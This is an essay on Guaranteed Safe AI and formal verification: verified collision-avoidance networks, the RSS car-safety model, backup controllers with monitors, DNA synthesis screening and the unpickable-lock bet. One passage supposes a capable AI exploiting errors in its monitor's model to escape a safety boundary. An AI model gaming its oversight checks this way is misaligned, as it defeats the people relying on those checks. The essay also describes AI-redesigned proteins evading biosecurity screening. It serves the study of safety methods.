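
The team checked ten properties. One of the most important was that the networks never advise "clear of conflict" in certain encounters with an intruder directly ahead, and all 42 networks tested for it passed. For another property, about distant and slower intruders, the tool found proofs for 41 networks after a total of 110 hours of computing and ran out of time on four. One network broke a property about consistent advice, confirming a fault already suspected from simulations, and the team planned to retrain it. A further property failed on 35 networks, but the team decided that the behaviour was acceptable and the specification was wrong, as it often was in the seL4 work.

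Reluplex uses rounded arithmetic for speed, and Katz and colleagues acknowledge that they therefore cannot guarantee its answers are sound. The properties they checked also cover only the networks' advice. Proving that two aircraft stay apart requires a closed-loop analysis, which follows the advice, the resulting motion and the next advice in turn, for every situation that could arise. In a 2019 analysis of this kind, Kyle Julian and Mykel Kochenderfer, who had also worked on Reluplex, proved that networks modelled on ACAS X were safe as long as the aircraft kept within set limits on their motion, but found potentially unsafe encounters when they loosened the limits.

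*Conv-Reluplex* (2026) builds on the same method for convolutional networks, which engineers commonly use to recognise objects in images. Such networks are difficult to verify partly because of their size and partly because the properties to check are hard to define. Katz and colleagues could define theirs in terms of distances and angles, but nobody has a formula for which arrangements of pixels show a pedestrian.

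### The distance between two cars

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) proposes Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), the best-known formal safety model for cars. The researchers, who worked at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, wanted proofs about driving decisions partly because they calculated that they would need to test-drive some thirty billion miles to establish a sufficiently low death rate.

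The simplest RSS rule sets the gap that a car must keep from the car in front. It assumes the worst that the model permits. The front car brakes as hard as it can. The rear car goes on accelerating during its response time, then brakes only as hard as it has promised to. The gap has to be at least

*d* = *vρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v* + *aρ*)²/2*m* − *w*²/2*f*

or zero if this is negative. Here *v* and *w* are the speeds of the rear and front cars, *ρ* is the response time, *a* is the rear car's highest acceleration during that time, *m* is the least braking it will then apply, and *f* is the hardest braking of the front car.

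Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres a second (72 km/h), the response time is 0.5 seconds and *a* is 2 m/s². The rear car will brake at 4 m/s² or more, and the front car at 8 m/s² or less. During the response time, the rear car covers 10 + 0.25 = 10.25 metres and reaches 21 metres a second. It then needs 21²/8 = 55.1 metres to stop. The front car stops in 20²/16 = 25 metres. The safe gap is 10.25 + 55.1 − 25 = 40.4 metres. The table shows how much this gap depends on the braking assumptions.

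| Situation | Rear car brakes at least | Front car brakes at most | Safe gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original assumptions | 4 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 40.4 m |
| Front car has better brakes | 4 m/s² | 10 m/s² | 45.4 m |
| Rear car is on a slippery road | 3 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 58.8 m |
| Front car could stop instantly | 4 m/s² | No limit | 65.4 m |

If the rear car keeps 40.4 metres back and the front car then brakes at 10 m/s², the guarantee fails. In the worst case, the rear car needs five metres more than it has and hits the front car at about 6 metres a second. The rear car cannot measure the front car's braking ability, so someone has to choose a value for *f*. This involves the same trade-off as choosing the ceiling on the water tank's inflow. With no limit on the front car's assumed braking, the rear car would have to treat every vehicle ahead as if it were standing still, and traffic could not flow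 normally. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set these values.

The proof that the rule works is by induction. While the gap is safe, the car may drive in any way. Once the gap becomes unsafe, the car has its response time and must then brake at *m* or more until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. The formula leaves just enough room for this, so the car reaches the next safe moment without a collision, and the same argument applies from there. The car can also apply the rule to each neighbour separately and obey the strictest limit on its acceleration. The method is practical largely because nobody has to analyse all the vehicles on a motorway together.

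The 2017 proof was done on paper, but *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) reports a machine-checked proof for movement along the lane, using KeYmaera X, the successor to the prover that Jeannin and colleagues first used. The paper also translates the model into program code in a way that preserves the proof, and derives monitors from the model to measure how well a driving simulation agrees with it.

### Strangers on the road

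A car in the middle lane of a busy motorway has vehicles on all sides and cannot stop one of them from driving into it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues remark that a car could avoid such situations only by staying in the parking lot. Their specification, RSS, therefore requires that a car never cause an accident, rather than that it never be in one. It defines "cause" using a formal version of the duty of care in tort law, with rules that include not hitting anyone from behind, not cutting in recklessly and taking care where visibility is poor. If every road user kept to the model's assumptions and followed the rules, there would be no accidents.

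*Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) points out that these rules rely on a distinction between assertive and aggressive driving, which depends on what a particular society accepts. So even in this narrow domain, the specification includes a social norm. The designers dealt with this by writing down one interpretation of the norm, which courts and regulators can dispute. They did not try to model how drivers think.

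In 2020, Christian Pek and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich applied similar reasoning to whole driving plans. While the car drives, their program computes all the places other road users could reach without breaking traffic law. It accepts a new plan only if the car's path avoids all those places and the car can still finish with a safe fallback manoeuvre, such as a stop. Otherwise the car carries out the last fallback that passed the check. In tests on critical situations recorded in real city traffic, the car followed only safe paths, even with a planner that ignored other road users.

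These results are impressive, but in the limit P(harm) ≤ *b* + *g* they again address only *b*. Lawful behaviour includes much more than likely behaviour, but it excludes drivers who run red lights, and they cause many of the accidents that people want self-driving cars to avoid. An object that the model has no category for, like a mattress sliding off a lorry, may also violate the assumptions about braking. Every proof here also assumes that the sensors have correctly detected the objects and their positions and speeds, so if the car's cameras miss a cyclist, the calculation leaves out the distance to the cyclist.

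Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues handle sensing separately, using statistics. They propose independent sensing systems, at least two of which can detect any given object, and estimate that about 100,000 hours of recorded driving would be enough to validate them. The number can be this low only if the systems fail independently. Fog or low sun can impair several sensors at once, so engineers would have to show that such simultaneous failures are rare enough.

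Conditions can also move outside the range a model covers while the car is driving. *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* (Zou, 2026) discusses a car that engineers have validated for a certain range of weather and sensor quality. If visibility deteriorates, the car has to detect the change and work out how it affects safety. Zou argues that today's learned world models are good at prediction but usually don't represent such assumptions and limits. They may have learned that fog is associated with collisions without representing how the risk would change if a sensor became less reliable. Zou presents this as a reason to build a different kind of world model, but her article doesn't test one.

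The Mobileye paper gives another argument against relying on a learned simulator. Suppose a simulator predicts the accident rate of one driving program very accurately. Engineers then install a new program that, once in a hundred million times, does something odd that confuses human drivers. The simulator may not include the drivers' reaction, because the old program never provoked it. A model of people that is accurate for one AI system can therefore be wrong for its successor. This would be a serious problem for Guaranteed Safe AI if it had to rely on learned models of human behaviour. Allowing for every lawful reaction avoids part of the problem, but makes the car drive more cautiously.

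### From first design to routine use

Formal work on these vehicles took years, and the vehicles themselves took longer.

| System | First design | Certified or routine use | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCAS | Late 1970s | Compulsory on large US airliners by the end of 1993 | About 15 years |
| ACAS X | Core method published in 2010 | Technical standard for airliners in 2018 | 8 years |
| Google's self-driving cars, later Waymo | 2009 | Driverless rides for the public in part of Phoenix in 2020 | 11 years |

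The 2018 date for ACAS X is the most generous of the three because it is the date of a standard, which lets manufacturers build and certify equipment but does not put it into aircraft. In 2015 Jeannin and colleagues expected the system to be operational around 2020. The Phoenix service covered a small area with good weather, and Waymo based its safety case mainly on testing, simulation and its driving record.

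None of these systems had to wait for a complete proof. The formal analysis of ACAS X ran alongside its development. In 2015 it assumed that the intruding aircraft flew straight, and six years later it covered an intruder that makes its own decisions. The machine-checked proof of 2023 also came six years after the RSS paper. AI-written proofs could probably shorten both intervals, but they would do less to shorten the ones in the table, which were spent largely on sensors, flight tests, road tests and reaching agreement among regulators and manufacturers.

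### Backup controllers and short proofs

Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the Guaranteed Safe AI paper and answered its critics, argues that a powerful controller may need proofs covering only the next few moments. She describes a design that pairs the controller with a simple backup known to be safe. The verifier has to prove only that the system will stay in a state from which the backup can recover for the next two time steps, not that the powerful controller is safe in the long run. If that proof fails, the backup takes over while recovery is still possible.

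Suppose the two cars are again travelling at 20 metres a second, the backup is "brake at 4 m/s² until stopped", and a monitor checks the gap every tenth of a second. Within two steps (0.2 seconds), the AI driver could accelerate to 20.4 metres a second while the front car slows to 18.4, which would raise the safe gap to 46.5 metres. If the present gap is 50 metres, it will still be at least 49.8 metres after those two steps, so the monitor allows the AI any action. If the present gap is 45 metres, it could shrink to 44.8, which would be too short. The monitor therefore starts the backup braking now, while the safe gap is still only 40.4 metres.

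*A Method for Formal Verification of Neural Network Collision Avoidance Controller* sorts encounters between aircraft along the same lines. In "safeable" states, the aircraft can avoid the intruder at the next step whatever it does now. In "critical" states, it can do so only if it takes the right action now. A backup has to step in at this point, so a monitor that recognises a critical state one step late is of little use. In "unsafe" states, no present action guarantees escape, and in "fail" states, a collision is unavoidable or already happening.

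Ammann's argument is correct, and it answers the objection that nobody can prove anything about an AI system's behaviour months ahead. But the short-term proofs depend on a claim with no time limit. The monitor can ignore what the AI driver will do in an hour because somebody has already shown that braking avoids a collision and that a stationary car can safely stay where it is indefinitely. That last claim isn't always true even of cars, because a car that stops on a level crossing or in a burning tunnel is still in danger. An aircraft cannot stop in flight, so a complete backup has to be able to fly it to a runway and land.

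Ammann names electricity grids, supply chains and research processes as promising areas for Guaranteed Safe AI. A grid can't safely stop, because supply has to match demand at every moment. Operators can cut off some customers as a fallback, but a blackout also harms people, and the specification would have to state how much of that harm is acceptable. A supply chain can usually stop for a few days before medicine or food runs low, which gives people time to take over. Stopping a laboratory's work is often harmless if nothing dangerous has left the building, though some experiments become dangerous when left unattended.

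The design gives the least protection when an action does its harm immediately. An operator can switch off an AI system that has published the recipe for a weapon, but people will already have copies. Likewise, if an AI system has talked an employee into handing over a password, shutting the system down does not make the password secret again. No recoverable state remains after such an action, so the check has to come before it and cover all its consequences. Ammann accepts a limit of this kind. She does not consider the approach promising for problems that depend on what particular individuals do, or for chatbots, whose natural language is too open for anyone to specify safety formally.

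Even where a fallback exists, the model determines the boundary of the recoverable states. An ordinary driving program would not search for errors in that boundary, but a very capable AI system pursuing some other goal might find them, for example by learning that the monitor overestimates how well the brakes work on wet leaves. The car would then leave the road even though the proof for the next two steps was valid under the model.

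## DNA synthesis machines that refuse dangerous orders

No backup controller can recall a virus once it is spreading, but DNA synthesis is a natural place to check for danger beforehand. A customer's order is a finite string of the letters A, C, G and T, so a program can read all of it before a machine builds the molecule. Many customers order from specialised companies, but some laboratories make their own DNA on benchtop synthesisers. *How to secure the DNA supply chain*, a report from the American think tank IFP, calls synthetic DNA the best chokepoint available, because almost every route to an engineered pandemic requires it and a few companies and countries dominate the supply of complex genes.

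Advocates of Guaranteed Safe AI chose DNA synthesis machines that refuse dangerous orders as an example, and critics say the same example shows that the whole programme is unrealistic. They disagree partly because they have different machines in mind.

### Two promises of different strength

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) imagine terrorists who use AI to design a deadly virus and hire a laboratory to make it. They want proofs to block the attack at every stage. AI systems would produce only designs that are "provably safe for humans", and "DNA synthesis machines would not operate without a proof of safety". Calling a design safe for humans is a claim about biology, but the machines' "proof of safety" could mean much less, because the paper also describes "provable contracts", in which secure hardware checks that an action complies with a formal rule before allowing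 it. The hardware can check a cryptographic signature, for example, which shows only that somebody approved the action.

Dalrymple and colleagues also make a strong claim and a weak one. In the strong one, an AI system verifies for any given sequence whether its "risk of harmful applications remains below a conservatively specified bound", using a world model of the relationship between molecular structures and disease. The weak one, from a list of easy early projects, is "DNA synthesizers that provably cannot synthesize certain pathogens", which requires only that somebody name the pathogens. They concede in a footnote that even a perfect model of physics would not settle whether a molecule is toxic, because that depends on facts about human cells that have to come from observation.

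### Simulating a human body

Andrew Dickson, the critic who used the Mars lander example, disputes the strong claim. A sequence can do harm in many ways, for example as the genome of a new virus or by insertion into a person's own DNA. He argues that even for viruses alone, predicting precisely what a new one will do to people requires simulating the virus and a whole human body over several years.

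He compares this with a 2022 simulation in which researchers at the University of Illinois modelled 20 minutes in the life of a single cell. They chose a "minimal" cell of about two billion atoms because a human cell would have been too complicated. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, and a year contains about 26,000 periods of 20 minutes. Simulating every cell in the body for a year would therefore take about 10^18 times as much work, even if human cells were as simple as the minimal one and never affected each other.

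Dickson's second argument is that nobody could supply the starting data. A simulation has to begin from the state of a real body, and measuring that state may be harder than writing the model. In 2024, scientists at Google finished mapping about a millionth of a human brain. The project took years and produced 1.4 petabytes of data, which people still had to correct by hand. At that rate, a whole brain would require 1.4 million petabytes.

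In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds similarly objects that Tegmark and Omohundro are asking for "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". He says that the function of about 40 per cent of the RNA in humans is unknown, and that a proof of safety would also need quantum chemistry.

These arguments are convincing against a precise forecast, but a safety proof doesn't need one. Ammann replies that predicting how many times an infected person will cough would take an impossible amount of data, but showing that a virus cannot infect anyone might not. As with the water tank, an upper limit would be enough, but nobody knows of one for the harm a new sequence can do to a person. So the critics are right about the strong claim as it stands. Defenders have responded with weaker specifications, which avoid modeling some or all of the biology.

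Dickson also argues that a proof about a synthesiser would be so valuable that somebody would have produced one already if it were practical. This argument is weaker, because a laboratory gains little from buying a machine that refuses its orders. Manufacturers may have no proofs because no customer or regulator has asked for them.

### A list of permitted sequences

Omohundro replied to the critics that he and Tegmark had assumed a biosafety board would draw up a list of permitted sequences and the machine would refuse everything else. They had never proposed a system that would judge automatically which DNA is safe. He noted that the smallpox genome is public, yet anyone can buy a synthesiser for a few thousand dollars and make whatever they like with it. Under his scheme, a government database or a committee overseeing new research would sign each approved sequence cryptographically, and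 the machine would not start without a valid signature.

The world model for this has to describe strings of letters, signatures and the hardware that checks them, but no biology. It also has to assume that nobody has tampered with the machine to make it build something other than the approved sequence. The one-line specification is that the machine must never build a sequence without a valid signature. Engineers could prove this with the methods used for seL4, though they would need the usual assumption in cryptography that certain mathematical problems are too hard for a forger to solve.

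*Towards Hardware-Governed Benchtop DNA Synthesizers* (Srimokla and Petrie, 2026) proposes a design that combines ordinary screening, a regulator's signature without which the device will not run, and physical monitoring of the synthesis. The hardware for the screening and the signature check comes from proposals for governing AI chips.

However, the list blocks almost every new sequence. A gene of a thousand letters has 4^1000, or about 10^602, possible sequences, so no board could list all the harmless ones, and much of the value of synthetic DNA lies in trying sequences that nobody has made before. If a protein engineer wanted to test 10,000 variants of an enzyme and a reviewer spent ten minutes on each, the review would take nearly 1,700 hours, or about a working year. The board could instead sign a whole class at once, such as every variant that differs from the original enzyme in at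 most three places. But then it would need to know that no member of the class is harmful, which is again a biological question.

A permitted list fails to prevent harm mainly when the board makes a mistake. If reviewers sign a dangerous sequence because they don't recognise it, the machine will build it and the proof will still be valid. The board also approves a molecule rather than its use, so it cannot stop a customer from misusing an approved one. In the bound P(harm) ≤ *b* + *g*, the list makes *b* almost zero, and the risk of the board being wrong becomes part of *g*.

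### A list of forbidden sequences

The weak claim by Dalrymple and colleagues, about machines that cannot make certain pathogens, amounts to a list of forbidden sequences. This is close to what DNA companies already do. *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology* (July 2026) describes the process. A company compares the DNA in each order, and the protein it encodes, with databases of known pathogens, toxins and regulated agents. It checks the protein too because different DNA sequences can encode the same one. If the resemblance exceeds a threshold, the company reviews the order further. It also checks who the customer is and whether the stated purpose is plausible.

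The model again consists mostly of strings. Engineers could prove that a machine never builds a sequence whose score against any entry on the list exceeds the threshold. People need biology to choose the entries and the threshold. A lower threshold catches more of a pathogen's distant relatives, but also more harmless sequences that resemble it. A strict ban would also block much legitimate work on the listed pathogens, including vaccine research, so companies allow exceptions for customers they have checked. Those exceptions depend on human judgement, which the proof does not cover.

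A list of forbidden sequences misses any harmful sequence that does not resemble an entry. For a long time this was mainly a theoretical worry because designing a working protein from scratch was very hard, but AI design tools have made it a practical one.

*Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, *Science*, October 2025) tested the screening software that DNA companies use. The researchers used openly available AI tools to redesign proteins of concern, changing the sequence while trying to preserve the structure. The screening software could not reliably detect the redesigned versions. The researchers then worked with the software's makers on patches, which greatly improved detection of the versions most likely to work. GlobalSpec, an engineering news site, reported that the patched tools still missed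 a small share. The redesigned proteins existed only as computer predictions, so the study does not show how many would have been dangerous.

*The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, July 2026), a follow-up by the same group, tested four patched programs on short pieces of redesigned proteins instead of whole ones. Two programs performed well without further changes, even on pieces shorter than the 2024 American screening framework then required. A third missed too many pieces and the fourth raised too many false alarms, but newer versions of both did better. The paper also cites laboratory work on harmless proteins suggesting that current design tools struggle to make a protein that still works and differs enough to escape the patched programs.

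For now, the forbidden list works better than the first headlines suggested, but this depends on the limits of today's design tools, and no theorem guarantees that it will last. Wittmann and colleagues expect screening by resemblance to fail if design tools can make working proteins that barely resemble natural ones. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* (February 2026) presents a free screening system that also runs on benchtop machines and keeps customers' orders private. It too predicts that progress in protein design will gradually undermine such screening, though perhaps only after many years.

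### Who has to screen

A screening list only works on machines that use it. About 80 per cent of synthesis orders are screened, according to *More Than Just A, T, C, and G*, a forum post. IFP estimates that roughly 80 per cent of commercial providers would have to screen to reduce the risk meaningfully. The first figure counts orders and the second counts providers, so they can't be compared directly. A few large companies can account for most orders while many small ones screen nothing. IFP argues that incomplete coverage can still deter an attacker who does not know which companies screen.

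Governments have begun to act, mostly without making screening mandatory. *Synthetic nucleic acids in a post-agent biosecurity Era* (April 2026) reports that Britain, the United States, New Zealand and the European Union have all put forward guidance or legislation on screening, still based on lists of known agents. In the United States, executive orders by Presidents Biden and Trump made federal funding conditional on buying from providers that screen. Transformer's *AI and synthetic DNA could be a lethal combination* argues that this is not enough and that screening should be legally required for everyone. Benchtop machines are harder to regulate than companies, and IFP's *Securing benchtop DNA synthesizers* finds gaps in the existing rules for them.

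### A statistical guarantee for unfamiliar toxins

If resemblance is not enough, a screener could try to judge what a sequence does. *Beyond sequence similarity* (May 2026) argues for this and proposes starting with toxins, which are the easiest, before moving on to the more complicated ways pathogens cause disease. It considers this feasible because very few possible proteins do anything, and the physical constraints on those few are regular enough for a program to learn. Wittmann and colleagues say that none of the early systems of this kind is ready for use.

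Hasan (2026), in *CRC-Screen*, a preprint, shows what sort of guarantee such a system could carry. The method chooses an alarm threshold by testing the screener on known toxins. If it misses *m* out of *n* of them at a given threshold, the expected miss rate for new toxins of the same kind is at most

(*m* + 1)/(*n* + 1)

With 55 toxins and no misses, Hasan can certify a miss rate of 1/56, or about 1.8 per cent. Certifying a rate of one in a thousand would require at least 999 toxins and no misses.

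This holds only if the new toxins statistically resemble the test set. Hasan tested what happens when they don't by withholding each of ten biological families of toxin in turn, with the limit set at 5 per cent. A screener that relied on sequence resemblance alone could meet the limit only by flagging every harmless protein as well. A screener that also used a panel of five language models and a measure of similarity between text descriptions missed none of the withheld toxins and raised one false alarm.

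The guarantee was much weaker than the performance. Hasan had to add a term of 19 to 44 percentage points for the difference between familiar and unfamiliar families, so the certified miss rate was between 24 and 49 per cent. Even this relies on a rough estimate of the difference. In this example of *b* + *g*, *b* is 5 per cent and nearly all the uncertainty is in *g*.

A more basic security problem is that the language models read a description of each protein, including its name and function, and someone planning an attack would not supply an honest one. Hasan's limit is also an average over toxins, so it may not hold for the one an attacker chooses.

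### Can the virus enter a human cell?

Ammann's proposal is the only one of the three specifications that is meant to prove something about harm itself. To infect a person, a virus has to get into human cells. She suggests modelling how each protein that a virus encodes would interact with each protein on the surface of human cells, within a patch of cell membrane about 100 nanometres in radius. If no viral protein can get the virus into a cell, the virus cannot infect anyone, and the machine may build its genome.

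This is a much smaller task than simulating a body. If a virus has 10 proteins and human cells have 3,000 kinds of surface protein, there are 30,000 pairs to check. The checker can treat each pair separately, without any information about the patient's brain or medical history.

However, the test is a sound overapproximation only if it includes every route into a cell, and pairs of proteins don't cover them all. Influenza viruses attach to sugars on the cell surface, and HIV normally needs two different human proteins, one after the other. A sound model would have to include sugars, fats and combinations of molecules, and allow for differences between people and between types of cell, so the number of cases would grow quickly. Each case would also need a proven limit on the calculation's error, and programs that predict how proteins bind can be accurate on average without providing one.

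If the test were cautious in every case, it would block many harmless orders. If the checker wrongly suspected one harmless pair in 10,000, and its errors were independent, it would clear a harmless virus with 30,000 pairs only about 5 per cent of the time. It would also reject about a quarter of harmless single proteins with 3,000 pairs each. Ammann accepts that her test would rule out some useful gene therapies, which work by carrying genes into human cells.

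She therefore adds a second stage. Researchers would look for an antibody that neutralises each suspicious protein, and machines would refuse a sequence only if the researchers found none. Hospitals would be able to make the antibodies quickly, and a monitoring network would look for the threats they counter. This would let more useful work through, but the safety of a permitted sequence would then depend on laboratories finding the right antibody and hospitals delivering it in time. Ammann acknowledges that all this is beyond current capabilities.

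Even a perfect entry test would not cover toxins, bacteria, diseases of crops and livestock, or harm that doesn't involve a synthesiser. It would also miss viruses that cannot infect people today but might acquire the ability by mutation.

### What is provable now, and how soon it could be in use

Existing methods can prove that a machine meets the first two specifications, because these describe what it does with strings. Proving the third would require biological knowledge that nobody has yet. The times below are rough estimates for new machines in countries that decide to require the check.

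| Specification | What engineers could prove now | What is missing | Time to routine use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted list | The machine builds only signed sequences | A body to review and sign sequences | 3 to 5 years |
| Forbidden list | The machine builds nothing too similar to a listed sequence | Agreement on the list and the threshold | 2 to 4 years; companies already screen without a proof |
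| Entry test | Nothing about real viruses | Models of cell entry with proven error limits | At least 15 years, with no reliable upper limit |

Proof would take only a small part of the time needed for the two lists. If the program that checks signatures had 2,000 lines and took as much work per line as seL4, proving it correct would take between three and five and a half person-years, and AI tools could probably reduce that. Manufacturers would still have to redesign their machines, and governments would have to agree on rules and set up reviewing bodies. The 2024 American framework gave providers two years to make one technical change, recognising shorter pieces of DNA. Replacing machines already in laboratories would take longer than the table indicates.

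The forbidden list comes sooner than the permitted list because companies already have the databases and the reviewers, although it is slightly harder to specify. A regulator could combine the two by automatically signing any order that passes the screening and sending the rest to a committee. This would let most research continue, but the guarantee for automatically signed orders would be no stronger than the screening.

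The estimate for the entry test is the least certain. AI might greatly speed up the modelling, but researchers would still have to measure how real viruses and cells behave to establish the error limits, and some of those experiments are dangerous and slow. ACAS X took eight years even though its designers already knew the physics, so fifteen years would be quick for a subject where much of the science is missing.

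Governments could require either list without a halt, so a halt would matter mainly for the entry test. It might also keep the forbidden list useful for longer, but only if the halt covered specialised protein-design tools as well as general AI. Some of those tools are already freely available and would remain so during a halt.

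## A bet on a provably unpickable lock

The proofs about seL4 and DNA machines that check signatures assume that nobody has tampered with the hardware. A mechanical lock is about the simplest object for testing whether proofs can cover hardware under attack. It has a few dozen parts and no software, and anyone can see whether an attack worked.

In their August 2024 essay, Goldhaber and Omohundro listed a "provably unpickable mechanical lock" among their proposed projects. They suggested simulating locks and ways of picking them, then using AI to generate designs along with proofs that they cannot be mechanically picked. In a comment on the essay, Zac Hatfield-Dodds called the idea "a beautifully compact crux for the overall approach". He offered to bet up to $10,000, at odds of up to 10 to 1, that nobody would try it or that the lock would fail in design, in manufacture or when someone tried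 to pick it, and Goldhaber accepted.

### The terms

Goldhaber staked $1,000 against Hatfield-Dodds's $10,000. Hatfield-Dodds wins unless, by the end of 2026, somebody has produced a formally verified lock design, a proof that the lock cannot be mechanically picked, and at least three consistent physical copies. If the copies exist, expert lockpickers have until the end of 2027 to try to pick them, perhaps in an open challenge at the hacker conference DEF CON. Goldhaber wins if credible attempts fail, and Hatfield-Dodds wins if one succeeds. If nobody makes a credible attempt, or it is unclear whether anyone made the locks, each man gives half his stake to charity.

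The design must also allow at least a thousand different keys, and the pickers must be able to study it beforehand. Hatfield-Dodds pointed out that a secret design would show only that secrets are harder to exploit. He asked for three copies partly because somebody might bend a part a few hours into a contest. The arbiter is Raemon, who helps run the forum LessWrong and expected to go by his colleagues' majority vote.

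Goldhaber could reasonably take the bet without thinking the lock was likely. Leaving aside the neutral outcomes, he breaks even if his chance of winning, *p*, satisfies 10,000*p* = 1,000(1 − *p*), so *p* = 1/11, or about 9 per cent.

### Pins, tolerances and mallets

In an ordinary pin tumbler lock, the key turns a cylinder called the plug. Spring-loaded stacks of pins, say five, reach from the lock's body into the plug and stop it from turning. Each stack has a cut at its own height, and the right key lifts all five cuts to the edge of the plug at once. With ten possible heights for each stack, there are 10^5 = 100,000 possible keys.

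A picker can solve the lock one stack at a time instead of trying every combination of heights. Nobody can drill five holes in a perfectly straight line, so when the picker twists the plug gently, one stack jams before the others. The picker lifts that stack until the plug gives slightly, then finds the next one that jams. With at most ten heights to try for each stack, the search takes no more than 5 × 10 = 50 steps.

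A model with perfectly aligned holes leaves this attack out. In such a model, all five stacks jam at the same time and the plug moves only when all of them are set correctly, so a partial success gives the picker no information. A proof that rules out picking in this model would not apply to any lock a factory can make.

Loose tolerances also reduce the number of keys an attacker has to try. Schneier (2011), in *Brute-Force Safecracking*, describes a robot that opens a safe by trying one combination after another. Its builders cut the number of possibilities by about a factor of ten by using the slack in the mechanism and skipping combinations the lock does not allow, and the robot needed only a few hours. Suppose each stack in the five-stack lock also accepts the heights just above and below the right one. Four well-chosen heights then cover all ten, so 4^5 = 1,024 keys are enough to open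 any of the locks.

A sound model would therefore give each dimension as a range. Omohundro recommends using ranges for physical systems generally, but he acknowledges that the crudest version is far too pessimistic. If *x* lies between 0 and 1, simple interval arithmetic puts *x* − *x* between −1 and 1, although the true value is always 0. Similarly, if one drilling error shifts two holes in a lock by the same amount, their alignment is unaffected, but the crude calculation counts the error twice. More careful methods track such connections and take more computing.

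The ranges also have to allow for wear. A proof that assumes the dimensions of a new lock may not hold after 50,000 turns of the key, but wider ranges make the theorem harder to prove. The model has to include forces as well as shapes, because a "bump key", a key with every cut filed down to the lowest depth, can open many front doors. The attacker inserts it and taps it with a mallet, which makes the pins jump clear for an instant. A model in which parts move only when pushed slowly would not cover this attack.

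Omohundro's preferred design would physically separate the part that senses the key's pattern from the part that checks it, so that an attacker at the keyhole learns nothing about the right key. One way to state this is to write *F*(*k*, *u*) for everything an attacker can feel or hear after making the movements *u* on a lock with code *k*. The requirement is that

*F*(*k*, *u*) = *F*(*k*′, *u*)

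for any two codes *k* and *k*′ and any movements that open neither lock. This resembles the confidentiality theorem for seL4, except that the kernel's model could leave out time and sound. No two pieces of metal feel exactly alike, so for a real lock the equation has to become a limit on how much they differ, set below what the attacker's tools can detect. Schneier mentions a champion safecracker who opened a safe by feel and sound in 5 minutes and 19 seconds.

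Omohundro argues that every engineering discipline already has precise models, and cites a handbook of mechanical design full of differential equations. However, his essay with Goldhaber lists a formal model of mechanical engineering as a separate project, because many of the field's practices are not yet in a form that a theorem prover can use. Engineers also developed those equations mainly for expected loads, which seldom include deliberate attacks, such as a burglar hitting a lock with a mallet.

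### What counts as picking

Other participants in the discussion soon asked what "picking" meant. One asked whether it would count to use a custom device that opened the lock without damage but in a way that would surprise a traditional lock picker. Another asked about an electronic key with adjustable cuts and pressure sensors, which could be either a pick or a key.

The agreed terms raise the same difficulty. A lock has to open for the right key, so an attacker who carries all thousand keys and spends ten seconds on each will get in within three hours. The definition must therefore exclude trying keys in turn, limit the time allowed, or require many more keys than the bet does. The specification must also require the right key to open the lock, because otherwise a solid block of steel would meet it.

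One participant thought that defining "picking" was so large a part of the task that the two men should not try to do it before betting. The arbiter could decide later whether the proof's definition was adequate. This is sensible for a bet, but it leaves an important part of the guarantee to human judgement. The contestants at DEF CON would look for whatever the definition had missed.

Omohundro agreed that any formal security claim is relative to a specified class of attackers. For the most important infrastructure, he wants proofs that hold against any agent that obeys the laws of physics. Tegmark set the same standard in a 2023 talk, saying he wanted harm to be impossible under those laws. No lock can literally meet this standard, because drilling through a lock is physically possible, so someone still has to decide which physically possible attacks the theorem leaves out.

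### Goldhaber's estimate falls below 10 per cent

Goldhaber later told Hatfield-Dodds that he put his chance of winning below 10 per cent. He had expected at least one relevant project combining physical and computer security to start in the previous six months, but none had. He did not concede, because he was unsure how far progress in AI alone might go. His new estimate was close to his break-even point of 9 per cent, so the two men nearly agreed about the bet.

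The bet was still open in early October 2026, and no verified design appears to have been published. If no one produces a verified design and three copies of the lock before the end of December, Hatfield-Dodds will win without anyone having tried to pick one.

That outcome would be weak evidence about feasibility. The probability of success is the probability that somebody tries, multiplied by the probability that they succeed if they try. Suppose Goldhaber had begun with 40 per cent for the first and 30 per cent for the second, or 12 per cent overall. Six months without a project might reduce the first to 15 per cent and the total to 4.5 per cent, without changing his opinion of whether such a lock is possible. Hatfield-Dodds had offered to discuss a bet conditional on a registered attempt, which would have tested feasibility alone, but the final terms did not include that condition.

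There are ordinary reasons why nobody tried. Shallow Review's *Guaranteed-Safe AI*, an entry in a survey of safety research, estimates that the approach has 10 to 100 full-time researchers. Tegmark's group was busy verifying software, and Goldhaber and Omohundro had advised waiting for better AI tools. The stake would pay for only a few weeks of a specialist's time, whereas the proof of seL4 took 20 person-years. Still, the people best placed to build the lock chose other work, which is weak evidence that they expected the lock to be slow to build or not worth the trouble.

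In a comment on Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, Hatfield-Dodds called the approach "vaporware" and said he would love to see a demonstration and perhaps lose his bet. Another commenter thought this was unfair because the Guaranteed Safe AI paper was less than a year old and several researchers had planned to do conceptual work first and use AI tools later.

Making locks and finding people to attack them do not seem to be the obstacle. In 2026, the YouTube channel Works By Design built a lock on a principle much like Omohundro's. Turning the key moves the whole internal mechanism out of reach of tools, as *The Unpickable Lock* (Vedhathiri, 2026) explains. *Defeating the Works By Design's Unpickable Lock* (techymagthings, 2026) reports that the channel sent a few copies to lock pickers, who defeated the lock. Freezenet's *Works By Design ‘Unpickable’ Lock Picked By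 Georgia Jim* describes another expert picking one of the channel's locks. One video channel was thus able to build a lock and have it tested, though without a proof of its security.

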